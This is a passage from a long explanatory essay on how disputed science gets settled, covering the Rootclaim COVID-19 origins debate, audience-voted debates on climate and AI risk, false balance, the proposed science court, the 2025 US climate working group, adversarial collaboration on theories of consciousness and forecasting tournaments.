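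The judges' figures partly support Wilf. They gave the furin site factors of 20 and 25, close to what he had asked for. But they also cut Miller's market figure to between a fifth and a tenth of what he had claimed, and both said they had not relied on the calculation alone. Wilf's caution probably hurt his case, though nobody can say whether it was why he lost.

Alexander warns against making too much allowance for error. Someone who gave a 1% chance to each of a hundred far-fetched ways the sun might fail to rise would conclude that it probably won't rise tomorrow. He finds another of Wilf's points more useful, that strong evidence should rarely turn up on both sides. If the market is 10,000-to-1 evidence for a natural origin and the furin site is 10,000-to-1 evidence for a leak, then an extraordinary coincidence happened whichever is true. More likely, somebody has overestimated one of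 them. Alexander lowered some of his own figures for this reason.

### Multiplying too many steps

During the debate, Miller showed a slide that put the chance of a lab leak at about 1 in 5 × 10²⁵. The figure came from multiplying about twenty separate small probabilities.

Multiplying this way works only if each probability takes the earlier steps into account. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that an engineer would choose an unusual furin site, and a 1 in 20 chance that an engineer would put the extra building block found in this virus in front of it. Multiplying these gives 1 in 200. But someone who has already chosen an unusual site may be trying out unusual designs, and might add the extra block half the time. The right answer would then be 1 in 20. Small errors also build up, so if each of twenty probabilities is half what it should be, the result is about a million times too small.

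Stansifer's much more careful calculation has a milder version of this problem. An institute that did this kind of work would be more likely than most to have a suitable virus, the tools to engineer it and a way of growing it. If it was certain to have all three, the calculation should leave those steps out, and his final odds would fall from 1,300:1 to 65:1. He may have allowed for some of this when he chose the numbers.

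The six estimates differ by more than 23 orders of magnitude, or by a factor of about 700,000 if Miller's is excluded. The larger figure is misleading because, as Alexander accepts in his follow-up, Miller's numbers were "100% trolling", a response to Wilf's mention of odds of 700 million to 1 for a lab leak before any allowance for error. Alexander apologised for having presented Miller's numbers as a serious estimate.

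The four people with no stake in the bet differed much less. Alexander described the gap as about fiftyfold, but the figures in the table differ by a factor of nearly 80. The gap mattered little here because all four strongly favoured a natural origin. On a more balanced question, an error of that size would cut the estimated probability of a lab leak from 80% to about 5%.

Other analysts have used the same method and reached the opposite conclusion. Andrew Levin, an economist at Dartmouth College, multiplies four Bayes factors (2.3, 20, 27 and 12) and gets 14,900 to 1 for a lab leak. His evidence for a leak includes the pattern of cases among the market's vendors. The physicist Michael Weissman, in *Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, argues that Alexander did the Bayesian calculation badly, and Weissman's own calculation also favours a leak. All these analysts apply Bayes' rule, so their disagreement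 comes from the numbers they put into it, which none of them can look up.

### Evidence or skill?

Miller was an extraordinary debater for someone who had never debated before. He seemed to remember every study and often had slides ready for the exact challenge someone raised. In his closing argument, Wilf conceded that Miller knew much more about the origins of COVID-19 than Wilf's team did and had probably become the world's best-informed person on the subject.

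Some of this advantage was luck in who took part. A bet open to anyone tends to attract people who are unusually sure they will win. A different defender of natural origin might have done much worse against Wilf, and someone else might have argued for a lab leak better than he did.

But Miller won partly on the evidence, not by debating skill alone, because much of his knowledge consisted of facts the judges could check. For example, Wilf's team had cited 92 possible early cases, and Miller knew that investigators working with the World Health Organization (WHO) had reviewed all 92 and rejected them. He had also studied the question before he chose a side, and he says the evidence changed his mind. In Yudkowsky's terms, that makes him more like the curious inquirer than the hired arguer, at least until he took the bet.

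Wilf felt that the details had distracted the judges from the larger picture, which can certainly happen. Someone who doubts that aliens visit Kansas doesn't need to explain every reported sighting, but could lose a debate to an enthusiast who has researched one witness in depth. Alexander thinks the problem was that Wilf never managed to say what his larger picture was. Wilf seems to have meant the furin site and the outbreak's closeness to the laboratory, and the judges had taken both into account.

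Wilf would now prefer a written debate, with time to research replies and regular feedback from the judges. Alexander supports both changes but doubts they would have reversed the result.

### One rebuttal deeper

Even in a written debate, someone has to have the last word. One critic pointed out that a claim can look damning until someone answers it, then look damning again once someone rebuts the answer. A judge who stops at the wrong moment will reach the wrong conclusion about that claim.

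The DEFUSE funding application made the Wuhan institute look guilty, until Miller pointed out that the funder had rejected it and that the engineering was meant to happen in America. The judges heard only this part of the exchange. After the debate, a freedom of information request produced early drafts. In one comment, an American scientist assured the Chinese team that they would get to do some of the laboratory tests, although the application stressed American work to please the funder. That seemed to undo Miller's answer, but he replied that these tests were of a different kind from the work needed to make the virus.

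The dispute over the two forms of the virus, A and B, also continued. A Chinese team reported a patient in Shanghai whose virus seemed to be halfway between them, which would suggest that one had turned into the other in people after a single spillover. Miller answered that a later mutation could produce the same sequence, and that a single spillover at the market was also possible.

Sometimes further checking strengthens the original point. Wilf had relied on Connor Reed, a British man in Wuhan who said he caught COVID-19 in November 2019. Miller called Reed a liar, partly because of what he had told a newspaper about his dead kitten. Readers objected that cats do catch the virus, and that Reed had said he didn't catch it from the kitten. Alexander then compared Reed's interviews. In one, Reed said he spent less than a day in hospital, and in another he said two weeks. The readers' objections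 were partly right, but the conflicting accounts made Reed a less believable witness.

The commenter mike p blames the format for letting mistakes through, citing Miller's false claim about which mutations the virus would have gained if scientists had grown it in a certain kind of mouse. According to Alexander, though, Miller admitted this mistake during the debate. Nobody has counted how many points have shifted from one side to the other since the debate, or which side gained. Both sides say that the newer evidence favours them. Alexander gives no weight to such claims, because people tend to read new findings as support for what they already believe.

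### Who changed their minds

Alexander was close to 50% confident of a natural origin before the debate and about 90% confident after it, which implies a combined Bayes factor of about 9 for everything he saw. He was still at 90% after replying to his critics. A few other viewers say they moved from assuming a lab leak to being much less sure.

On the prediction site Manifold, bettors first gave the lab leak side about a 70% chance of winning the debate, then moved towards Miller as the recordings came out. A separate market on whether the lab leak theory was true fell only from about 70% to 60%. Bettors may have thought Miller was the better debater without being as convinced that he was right about the virus, or most people in the second market may not have watched the debate.

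Wilf did not change his mind. By the end of the debate, Rootclaim had published an updated analysis that gave a lab leak a higher probability than before. In *COVID origins debate*, his reply to Alexander, Wilf (2024) says that Alexander had not had time to understand the analysis. He argues that the market evidence is negligible and that everything else points to a leak. Miller declined his offer of a rematch.

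Alexander suggested another test of the method: Wilf could train five people to use it and see whether they independently reach similar numbers. Wilf doubted that this would convince many people, but had no better idea. The test would at least show whether the method measures something other than the judgement of the person using it.

Alexander still thinks the debate was worthwhile. He believes he learned more from watching 15 hours of debate than he would have from 15 hours of his own research, and he would take another debate's result seriously if the judges and debaters were as good. But he doesn't think that winning a challenge proves anything beyond the arguments made in it.

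### Where the question stands in 2026

The most thorough official review is WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), by an international scientific advisory group. The group found that the available scientific evidence best supports a natural origin, but that the question remains open. It accepted that the market played a significant part in the early spread, but could not tell whether the virus first infected people there or arrived with someone already infected. It found no scientific evidence that favoured deliberate engineering over natural mutation. It could neither rule out nor confirm a laboratory accident, because China had not supplied staff health records or details of safety practices at the Wuhan laboratories.

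According to WHO, China has also withheld hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients and detailed information about the animals sold in Wuhan's markets. Three members of the group, from China, Russia and Cambodia, asked not to be listed as authors, and a fourth resigned. Twenty-three of the original 27 members later restated the main conclusion in a *Nature* article, reproduced in *COVID's origins* from the University of Nebraska Medical Center.

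The group favours the same explanation as the two judges but is much less certain. The judges' final odds correspond to probabilities of 99.6% and 99.9%, which are hard to justify when so much of the evidence that could support a leak is missing.

American intelligence agencies disagree about the origin of COVID-19. FactCheck.org's *Paul Distorts Fauci's Diary Entry About COVID-19 and Wet Market* (2026) reports that the FBI, the CIA and the Department of Energy consider a laboratory origin most likely, though they don't agree on which one. Five other agencies favour a natural origin or are undecided. We can't learn much by counting agencies, since they may share sources, and "most likely" could mean 55% or 95%.

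The political argument intensified in the summer of 2026, when Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, released documents that she said showed Anthony Fauci, the former head of the government's infectious disease institute, influencing the agencies' assessments of the virus's origin (IANS, *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified documents alleging Fauci influenced Covid origin assessments*, 2026). If she is right, the assessments are less independent than they seemed, but this would not affect the samples from the market.

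In July Senator Rand Paul published Fauci's diaries and highlighted an entry from January 2020, in which Fauci wrote that the market was "not the source, it was the amplifier". Paul took this as proof that Fauci had privately rejected the explanation he gave in public. But FactCheck.org points out that in the next sentence Fauci wrote that the virus had jumped from animals to people somewhere. Fauci was also relying on an early study in which the first known patient had no connection with the market, a finding that scientists revised in 2021.

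None of this added to the science. On the day of Fauci's Senate hearing, Neergaard and Swenson (2026) reported in *Fauci's diary shows he thought Covid could be man-made* that there was no new scientific information in favour of a leak, and that many scientists considered a natural origin most likely.

The WHO group still wants the laboratories' records and an investigation of the farms and traders that supplied the market. Some of the evidence is probably permanently lost. According to Alexander, the Chinese authorities had the market's animals killed within weeks of the outbreak, without testing any raccoon dogs.

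## Should disputed science be argued on a stage or before a tribunal?

The two judges in the COVID-19 debate each worked for about 100 hours before deciding. Most public debates about science last one evening, in which a few experts speak on a stage and the audience votes.

### Two audiences vote

On 14 March 2007, the public debate series Intelligence Squared U.S. held a debate in New York on the motion that global warming is not a crisis. The novelist Michael Crichton, Richard Lindzen of MIT and Philip Stott of the University of London argued for the motion. Brenda Ekwurzel of the Union of Concerned Scientists, Gavin Schmidt of NASA and Richard Somerville of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography argued against it. The audience voted before and after the debate, and *The East Side Debate* lists the percentages. The vote counts in the table are calculated from those percentages.

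| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| For the motion (not a crisis) | 29.88% (49 votes) | 46.22% (104 votes) |
| Against the motion (a crisis) | 57.32% (94 votes) | 42.22% (95 votes) |
| Undecided | 12.80% (21 votes) | 11.56% (26 votes) |

The proposition clearly won, but more people voted after the debate than before it. May (2021) gives the hall's capacity as 258, and the only vote totals within that limit that fit the percentages are 164 before the debate and 225 after it. So at least 61 people voted only at the end, and the number of votes against the motion rose by one.

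We can't work out from the totals alone how many people the proposition persuaded. If the extra voters began with the same mix of views as everyone else, it gained about 37 people, a real success. The speeches might also have changed nobody's mind, but then nearly all the extra voters would have had to support the motion from the start, which is hard to believe.

The votes also don't show what the debate persuaded the audience of. Schmidt spent part of his time on the physics, and the Rosenkranz Foundation, which sponsored the series, quotes him calling greenhouse gases "very likely guilty" of causing the warming. A listener could accept this and still vote for the motion, because whether something is a crisis also depends on how much harm it does and how much the listener minds.

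The Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a similar event at Toronto's Roy Thomson Hall in June 2023, on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat (a threat to humanity's survival). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion, and Yann LeCun of Meta and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued against it, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023). Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*.

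The opposition won by gaining a few points, 4% according to the technology blog Global Nerdy, although a clear majority still supported the motion. The Hub reported the same vote under the headline *AI poses an existential threat, according to Munk Debates crowd* (2023). Both descriptions are accurate, but either one alone would give readers the wrong idea of the debate.

### What a swing measures

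Organisers have good reason to score a debate by the swing, the change between the votes taken before and after it. If only the final vote counted, a side could win just because the audience already agreed with it.

But the side that starts behind has more people to win over. If each side in Toronto had converted a tenth of the people who started out against it, the opposition would have gained 6.7% of the audience and lost 3.3%, winning by 3.4 points. That is about what happened, so the vote is what we would expect if the two sides were equally persuasive. This explains the New York result much less well, because more than half the people on each side would have had to switch.

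Changes of opinion in opposite directions also cancel out in the swing. The Hub's article reported that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions. If that figure is just the difference between the two votes, many more people may have changed their minds. In the example of equally persuasive sides, 10% of the audience changed their minds.

People can also vote dishonestly. A supporter of the opposition can vote for the motion at the start and against it at the end, and in Toronto three or four people in every hundred doing this would have produced the entire swing. At another Intelligence Squared debate, on whether major cuts in carbon emissions are worth the money, the organisers had to trust people to vote honestly. The moderator asked them to register their views "as you come in off the street", according to a transcript from Open to Debate.

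The New York audience had also chosen to be there. Henican (2007), in *The climate's just perfect for a debate*, describes them as several hundred well-dressed New Yorkers in an auditorium on Park Avenue. The same speeches might have had quite a different effect on people who would never choose to attend a debate.

In both cities, the organisers picked the speakers and the motion, and the ticket holders judged. Losing didn't oblige anyone to do anything. The format makes for an enjoyable evening, and some of the audience probably learned a lot, but the swing in votes is poor evidence about the climate or AI.

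### One expert from each side

A stage with three experts on each side also gives the impression that experts are evenly divided. But *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) reports that about 97% of both scientific reports and experts support the claim that people are warming the planet. Critics of the news media use the term "false balance" for coverage that gives two sides equal room when nearly all the experts are on one of them.

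An obvious remedy is to tell people how many experts hold each view. Koehler, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, tested whether this is enough, using answers from a panel of leading American economists. On some questions nearly all of them agreed. For example, 93% thought a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. They were split on others, such as whether a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs (38% agreed and 36% disagreed).

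Each of the 393 participants in the analysis saw the exact percentages for one question. Some also read two short comments, which they knew Koehler had picked so that one came from an economist who agreed and the other from one who didn't. On the questions where economists nearly all agreed, people who read the comments thought there was less agreement than people who saw only the percentages did. They were also less likely to think economists agreed enough to guide government policy. On the divided questions, the comments made little difference.

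This is a hard test, since the participants had the right numbers in front of them. But the effect can be small. In three similar experiments, people estimated the overall review scores of unnamed films from the number of good, mixed and bad reviews. In one, adding a quotation from the best review and one from the worst lowered the average estimate for good films from 89.6 to 87.1 out of 100. The quotations had more influence when participants had to rate each one before giving their estimate. Koehler suspects that a video of two experts arguing would distort people's impressions more than a couple of written sentences would. That seems likely, but his experiments didn't test it.

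He also chose topics on which few people have strong feelings, and asked participants what they thought the experts believed, not for their own views. Researchers at Northwestern University (2022) later ran three experiments on climate change. They found that false balance can make people doubt the scientific consensus and wonder whether the issue is worth taking seriously. In these experiments, a statement stressing how widely experts agree did reduce the weight people gave to the dissenter.

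Organisers could also invite more scientists from the majority. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, discuss this as one way to give each position a weight that matches the evidence for it. But even three scientists against one would make a 97% consensus look like 75%. The organiser also has to know beforehand which position the evidence supports, which is easy enough with vaccines but was the question that the debate on the origin of COVID-19 was supposed to answer.

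### Should scientists stay away?

Many scientists refuse to share a stage with people who deny well-established findings. They worry about false balance, and about time, because a false claim usually takes longer to answer than to make. If each claim took five seconds to make and 45 seconds to answer properly, a speaker could make nine claims in 45 seconds, and answering them would take nearly all of an opponent's seven-minute speech.

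The best evidence against staying away comes from six online experiments that two psychologists at the University of Erfurt published in 2019. The 1,773 participants first heard or read an interview with a science denier. Five experiments were about vaccination and one was about climate change. In one interview, the denier argued that nobody should expect people to accept a vaccine until it was 100% safe.

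The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of four endings. Some got no reply. Others heard from an advocate for science who gave the facts, such as the vaccine's safety record. For a third group, the advocate exposed the trick in the argument, pointing out that nobody can promise that any medical product, even aspirin, is 100% safe. The rest got both replies. Before and after, participants reported their attitude to vaccination or climate action and whether they intended to act on it.

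People were least favourable to what science recommends when the denier went unanswered. Those who also heard an advocate ended up about half a standard deviation more favourable. Giving the facts worked, and so did exposing the denier's trick, but using both was not reliably better than using one. The researchers found no sign that rebuttals backfired among people inclined to agree with the denier. If anything, rebuttals helped most among American conservatives and people with little confidence in vaccines, although the researchers call these comparisons only suggestive.

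Exposing tricks may also help speakers who are short of time. The researchers sort deniers' tricks into five types, including fake experts, conspiracy theories and impossible demands. These types turn up in disputes about all sorts of science, so a speaker could prepare five answers instead of hundreds. Even so, one sample reply that used both methods of rebuttal took about 165 words to answer a statement of about 110, and it did not address the denier's suggestion that "harmful substances may have entered your body."

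The advocate had an easier task in the experiments than in a real debate, because the advocate always spoke last. The researchers measured the effects immediately, so the benefit of replying may have faded later. A good reply also only limited the damage, and in most of the experiments people still ended up less favourable to the scientific position than they had been at the start.

So the advice depends on whether the event will happen anyway. A scientist should probably go if a television programme will interview the denier regardless, but the Erfurt researchers think refusing is better if it would get the debate cancelled. A well-known scientist who would draw the audience has more reason to refuse than a local doctor whom the organisers could easily replace.

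### A court for facts

Expert judges with plenty of time should be harder to mislead than an audience. In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an "Institution for Scientific Judgment", which journalists later renamed the science court. *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010) traces its history. Governments usually got scientific advice from committees, which Kantrowitz distrusted because their members often had preconceived ideas and did not have to answer to the public.

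The court was meant to rule on facts and leave values to politicians. Allan Mazur, a sociologist who independently proposed much the same thing, gives the example of nuclear power in *The Science Court* (1993). Scientific judges might be able to say whether a given dose of radiation would cause a certain number of cancers, but they have no special wisdom about how many cancers are acceptable in return for the electricity.

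In 1976 a task force under President Gerald Ford, chaired by Kantrowitz, worked out a procedure for the court. Interested groups would apply to argue each side, and the court would choose among them much as the government chooses contractors. The two sides would first list the facts they agreed on, then argue about the rest and cross-examine each other. The judges would be capable scientists from outside the disputed field, because specialists in it would probably have made up their minds already. The judges would publish their findings, including any question they could not answer. Officials would treat the findings as nonbinding advice.

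About 250 people came to a meeting on the plan in Leesburg, Virginia, that September, and by January the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had endorsed a trial. Then Jimmy Carter replaced Ford as president. His administration was not hostile to the idea but had other priorities, and the full trial never took place. A plan to use a science court in a Minnesota dispute over a high-voltage power line was never carried out either.

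Meanwhile, some critics feared a "supreme court" of science whose rulings would silence less prominent researchers. The lawyer Abraham Sofaer argued that adversarial procedures are designed to be fair to the parties, which is not the same as finding the truth. Richard Talbott thought anyone competent enough to judge would already have firm views. Barry Casper objected that facts and values can't be separated, because deciding which questions matter is a value judgement.

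Mazur calls the problem of separating facts from values a red herring. In his experience it was easy to ask whether the chemicals that leaked at Love Canal, a polluted neighbourhood in New York State, had made people ill without discussing what the government should do for them. But this doesn't fully answer Casper, because someone can choose a purely factual question whose answer would help their side. A court that ruled on deaths from reactor accidents but never on deaths from burning coal could get every fact right and still mislead the public about nuclear power.

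Mazur and Kantrowitz held some small trials, mostly at universities. In one, Mazur refereed a dispute over whether the electromagnetic fields around power lines are dangerous. Scientists on both sides had testified at the same hearings during three years of controversy but had never discussed their disagreements directly. Mazur asked the scientists who thought the lines were dangerous for a list of factual claims and sent it to their opponents, who complained that the claims were vague and untestable. The first group rewrote the list, and the opponents found the new version much better. Some of the disagreements disappeared once the two sides worded them more carefully.

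In all the trials, the sides disagreed about less than anyone had expected. Nobody could yet answer the few questions that remained, usually because the data did not exist. Mazur concluded, to his surprise, that the court did not need judges. If judges would report only that the evidence was insufficient, a referee who helped the two sides write down what they agreed and disagreed about would be just as useful.

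Mazur helped design the court and ran some of its trials, so his account of it may be generous. When one side of a dispute is wrong, people who hear only that the sides disagree may get the same impression of balance that Koehler warned about. But Mazur's proposal avoids many of the objections to the court, because it needs no neutral judge and nobody can mistake its result for an official truth.

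He also noticed that the side losing the political fight always wanted to take part. The winning side had to be pushed, because taking part could only hurt its position.

### Red teams and the 2025 climate report

In 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), proposed a "red team" exercise on climate science. The term comes from military planning, where a red team plays the enemy and looks for weaknesses. Pruitt's red team of scientists would attack the main findings of climate research, and a "blue team" would defend them. The White House stopped the plan before it started. The case doesn't quite fit Mazur's pattern, because Pruitt's side was in power. But his side had little support among climate scientists and had much to gain from appearing as one of two equal teams.

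One reasonable argument for this kind of exercise is that reviewers who agree with a report may skim the parts they like, while an opponent will check every line. Rotter (2026), in *Trump Admin Hires Skeptic to Run National Climate Assessment*, calls sceptical scrutiny of a government assessment "a stress test" and not a threat to the science. This fits the theory that opposed advocates search harder than a single neutral investigator. But Rotter was defending the appointment of a sceptic to run the assessment, which is a different job from criticising it because it carries authority over the result.

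In 2025 the US government tried something closer to a red team with no blue team. Energy Secretary Chris Wright picked five scientists for a Climate Working Group. According to the Los Angeles Times (2026), he did so shortly after the White House dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next national climate assessment. One member of the group was the physicist Steven Koonin, who had argued publicly for the red team in 2017. The group's report, published in July 2025, questioned how severe global warming is.

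EPA was then trying to revoke its 2009 endangerment finding, the official conclusion that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. Nearly all American climate regulation depended on that finding. EPA made one argument about what the law allowed and another that the science was not reliable enough. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that the scientific argument relied heavily on a draft of the working group's report.

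Climate scientists answered with a 450-page response, accusing the working group of quoting selectively, leaving out contrary results and making simple errors. Andrew Dessler, one of those scientists, describes the response in *The Fix Is Still In* (Dessler 2026). He is hardly neutral, since he calls the report "fossil-fuel propaganda", but his main complaint about the process doesn't depend on who is right about the climate. At a scientific journal, an editor decides whether authors have dealt properly with their reviewers' criticisms, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change appoints review editors to do the same for its assessments. Nobody did this for the working group, so it could ignore any criticism it didn't like.

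Two campaign groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and Union of Concerned Scientists (2025), also sued, alleging that the Energy Department had kept its climate working group secret for months and had chosen every member for scepticism about climate science. A 1972 law requires federal advisory committees to work in the open and forbids filling them with people who share one point of view. The department disbanded the working group and later stopped contesting the claim that it had broken the law. In December 2025 the judge, William Young, gave the department two weeks to hand over the working group's records, as reported in E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*.

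In January 2026 Young declared that the law did apply to the group. According to the Climate Litigation Database's summary of *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, he accepted that releasing the records had made up for the secrecy, and he dismissed EPA from the case. The Environmental Defense Fund and Union of Concerned Scientists had asked him to go further and void the group's creation and the department's use of it. An Energy Department spokesman accused the campaigners of trying to silence scientists and pointed out that the report was still in the public record. The case was about how the department had set up the group, so the ruling doesn't show whether the report is accurate.

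Two weeks later, EPA revoked the endangerment finding anyway. Daly (2026), in *Trump's EPA revokes scientific finding that underpinned US fight against climate change*, calls this the president's most aggressive step against climate regulation. By then the National Academies, which advise the government on science, had concluded that the evidence of harm had grown stronger since 2009. EPA based its decision on the legal argument alone. It stated in a footnote that it was not relying on the working group or its report, "in light of concerns raised by some commenters", according to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*.

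The critics had therefore got the report removed from the government's case, but the policy did not change. This fits a lesson Mazur drew in 1993 from the small trials, that once such disputes reach politics they are mainly political and only secondarily about science. A science court would not have changed the outcome, because officials could have ignored its findings and relied on another reason for the policy.

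Each side continued to question the other's panel. In August 2026 James Comer, a Republican committee chairman in the House of Representatives, demanded documents about how the National Academies had produced their review, which he considered biased. *Comer Demands National Academy of Sciences Turn Over Withheld Documents* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog critical of mainstream climate science, describes the demand. Checking a review for conflicts of interest is fair in principle, and the working group's opponents had asked for similar openness. But a committee of politicians is no better able than a judge to determine whether the science is right.

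In November 2026 Dessler wrote that one of the working group's authors had told him about a revised report that responds to the criticism. He wants the authors to answer their reviewers point by point and convince an independent editor that they have done so, but he doesn't expect them to.

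## Which other ways of handling disagreement do better, and on what evidence?

The scientists in Mazur's power-line trial narrowed their disagreement by rewriting a list of claims, without needing a judge or a winner. Several other methods also try to use disagreement without a contest. Researchers have tested some of them carefully, and the results are more modest than their supporters hoped.

### Talking it over without assigned sides

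The simplest alternative to a debate is to have people who disagree meet and talk. Nobody assigns them a side, and anyone can change position at any time.

In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber argue that human reasoning evolved mainly for this kind of exchange, to help people persuade others and judge what others tell them. Someone trying to persuade looks mostly for points that support her view, while a listener who wants to be well informed has good reason to tell strong arguments from weak ones. A person thinking alone therefore looks for arguments on one side and has nobody to check them, but members of a group can check each other.

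Their most striking evidence comes from a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards on a table show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The proposed rule is that if a card has a vowel, its number is even. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

The answer is E and 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Many people choose the 4, but nothing behind it could break the rule, because consonants may have even numbers too. Only about 10% of people get this right alone, but when people worked in groups, about 80% of answers were right.

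Some groups must have worked out the answer together, from members who were each partly wrong, rather than hearing it from one member who already knew it. If one person in ten can solve the puzzle alone, only 41% of groups of five would include such a person (1 − 0.9⁵). Transcripts show that most people changed their answer only once someone had thoroughly convinced them it was wrong, not simply because they deferred to whoever seemed cleverest.

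In another of Wason's puzzles, people guess a rule for sets of three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, and test their guess by proposing more sets. Even when researchers tell them to try to prove their own guess wrong, fewer than one in ten manage it. More people try when the guess seems to come from somebody else. This fits the theory well and is an argument for having opponents of some kind, whether or not the debate is scored.

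However, once someone explains the card puzzle, anyone can see that the answer is right. Mercier and Sperber report "very mixed results" for groups across different kinds of task, and the clear gains come from problems with a provable answer. Two biologists who disagree about the furin cleavage site have no such proof to settle the question. When Carro and colleagues had judges discuss a scientific question after a debate, the discussion made no difference to their accuracy.

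The theory also predicts good judgement only from listeners who want to be well informed. Tournament debaters who had persuaded themselves of an assigned case listened to their opponents for most of an hour and hardly changed their views. If everyone in a group already agrees, members can give each other new reasons for the shared view, and nobody challenges those reasons. The group then becomes more confident without learning whether it is right. Mercier and Sperber think this happens mostly when people who already agree have to hold a discussion, as on some juries and committees. When members disagree, discussion often brings their opinions closer together.

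A claim about why reasoning evolved is hard to test, but the group results don't depend on it. They support open discussion when people can recognise the solution to a problem, which they can't in most public disputes about science.

### Opponents who design the test together

Scientists who disagree usually run separate experiments and then criticise each other in journals. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman considered such controversies a waste of effort and proposed adversarial collaboration instead. The opponents design a study together and often ask a neutral colleague to oversee it. They also agree in advance which results would count against each of them, which debaters never have to do.

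*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) applied this method to two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it across a wide network in which the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is especially important. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and the network that matters is probably towards the back of the brain.

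Supporters of both theories worked with neutral researchers to agree on three predictions and on what would count as failure. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions*. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data, so that nobody with a theory to defend could influence the results.

The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers scanned the brains of 120 participants with magnetic resonance imaging and recorded magnetic fields from another 102. The remaining 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls, which gave the most precise measurements.

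| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which part of the brain holds information about what a person sees? | The prefrontal cortex holds it | The back holds it, and the prefrontal cortex adds nothing | Both parts distinguished faces from objects, but only the back clearly showed which way a face was turned. The prefrontal cortex added nothing |
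| What happens while the picture stays in view? | The prefrontal cortex has a burst of activity when the picture appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture does | The prefrontal cortex had the first burst but not the second. Some activity at the back lasted, but information about which way a face was turned did not |
| Which areas work in step with each other? | The prefrontal cortex and areas that recognise faces or objects, briefly | Visual areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | On the measure they had agreed to use, neither |

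The missing second burst is the most serious problem for workspace theory. The researchers recorded from 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex, and 123 of them picked up a response when a picture appeared. None of the 123 showed the two bursts that the theory predicted. The equipment could evidently detect that pattern, because it appeared in recordings from visual areas at the back of the brain.

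Integrated information theory passed the agreed test on how long activity lasts, although only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain tracked how long the picture stayed in view. It failed most directly when the researchers found no lasting coordination between visual areas. But they had only 12 electrodes in the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, so they could more easily have missed an effect there. An exploratory analysis with a different measure found brief links to the prefrontal cortex, which fits workspace theory.

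Ferrante and colleagues declared no winner. They listed each theory's failures, printed responses from both sets of supporters, and left readers to weigh the evidence. This seems better than a verdict, which would have hidden that both theories had failed at something important. It also gives each side a specific result to explain.

Supporters still have room to adjust their theories. The experiment tested where in the brain they expected to find consciousness, and they can change that prediction while keeping the theory's central mathematical or computational idea. One such change may be a reasonable correction, but making one after every failure would protect the theory from all evidence. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a paper from October 2026, supporters of workspace theory have already published their own reading of the results.

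There are also far more than two theories of consciousness. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown*, by a consciousness researcher, mentions a 2022 review that listed 22 theories based on the biology of the brain, and a broader 2024 list of more than 200. Even if one of the two theories tested had passed every test and the other had failed them all, the one that passed could still have been wrong.

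The collaboration didn't end the hostility either. In 2023, after the first results became public, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience, which PsyPost describes as a particularly low point. Calling it pseudoscience suggests that the theory doesn't deserve to be considered alongside its rivals at all. People talk about an opposing team this way, and the signatories did so just as the field had its best evidence so far about what the theory got right and wrong.

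The signatories did have a scientific argument, which was that the experiments hadn't tested the theory as a whole. Ferrante and colleagues accept that its mathematical core is difficult to test directly. But the letter also shows that an agreement between opponents binds only the people who make it, and others in the field can still use the results to attack the side they oppose.

One participant, the neuroscientist Christof Koch, did admit to losing a bet, as Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* recounts. In 1998, before he became a supporter of integrated information theory, he bet the philosopher David Chalmers that scientists would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Koch hasn't abandoned the theory, but his prediction had a deadline, which made its failure hard to deny.

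Koch and other leading theorists are still working together. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (February 2026), Gibbons, McBride and colleagues set out a plan for testing both theories in mice and non-human primates. Adversarial collaboration takes years and a lot of money, so it makes sense mainly for very important questions that a new experiment could help to answer.

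### Forecasts that someone will score

A forecasting tournament rewards people for being right. Participants give probabilities for future events, and organisers score them when the outcomes are known. The scoring penalises exaggeration, as did the prizes that Schwardmann and colleagues offered debaters.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues combined forecasting with argument in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants worked in teams, explained their forecasts in writing, and could earn money by persuading others.

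According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave humanity a 6% chance of going extinct by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. The two groups disagreed most about the danger from AI.

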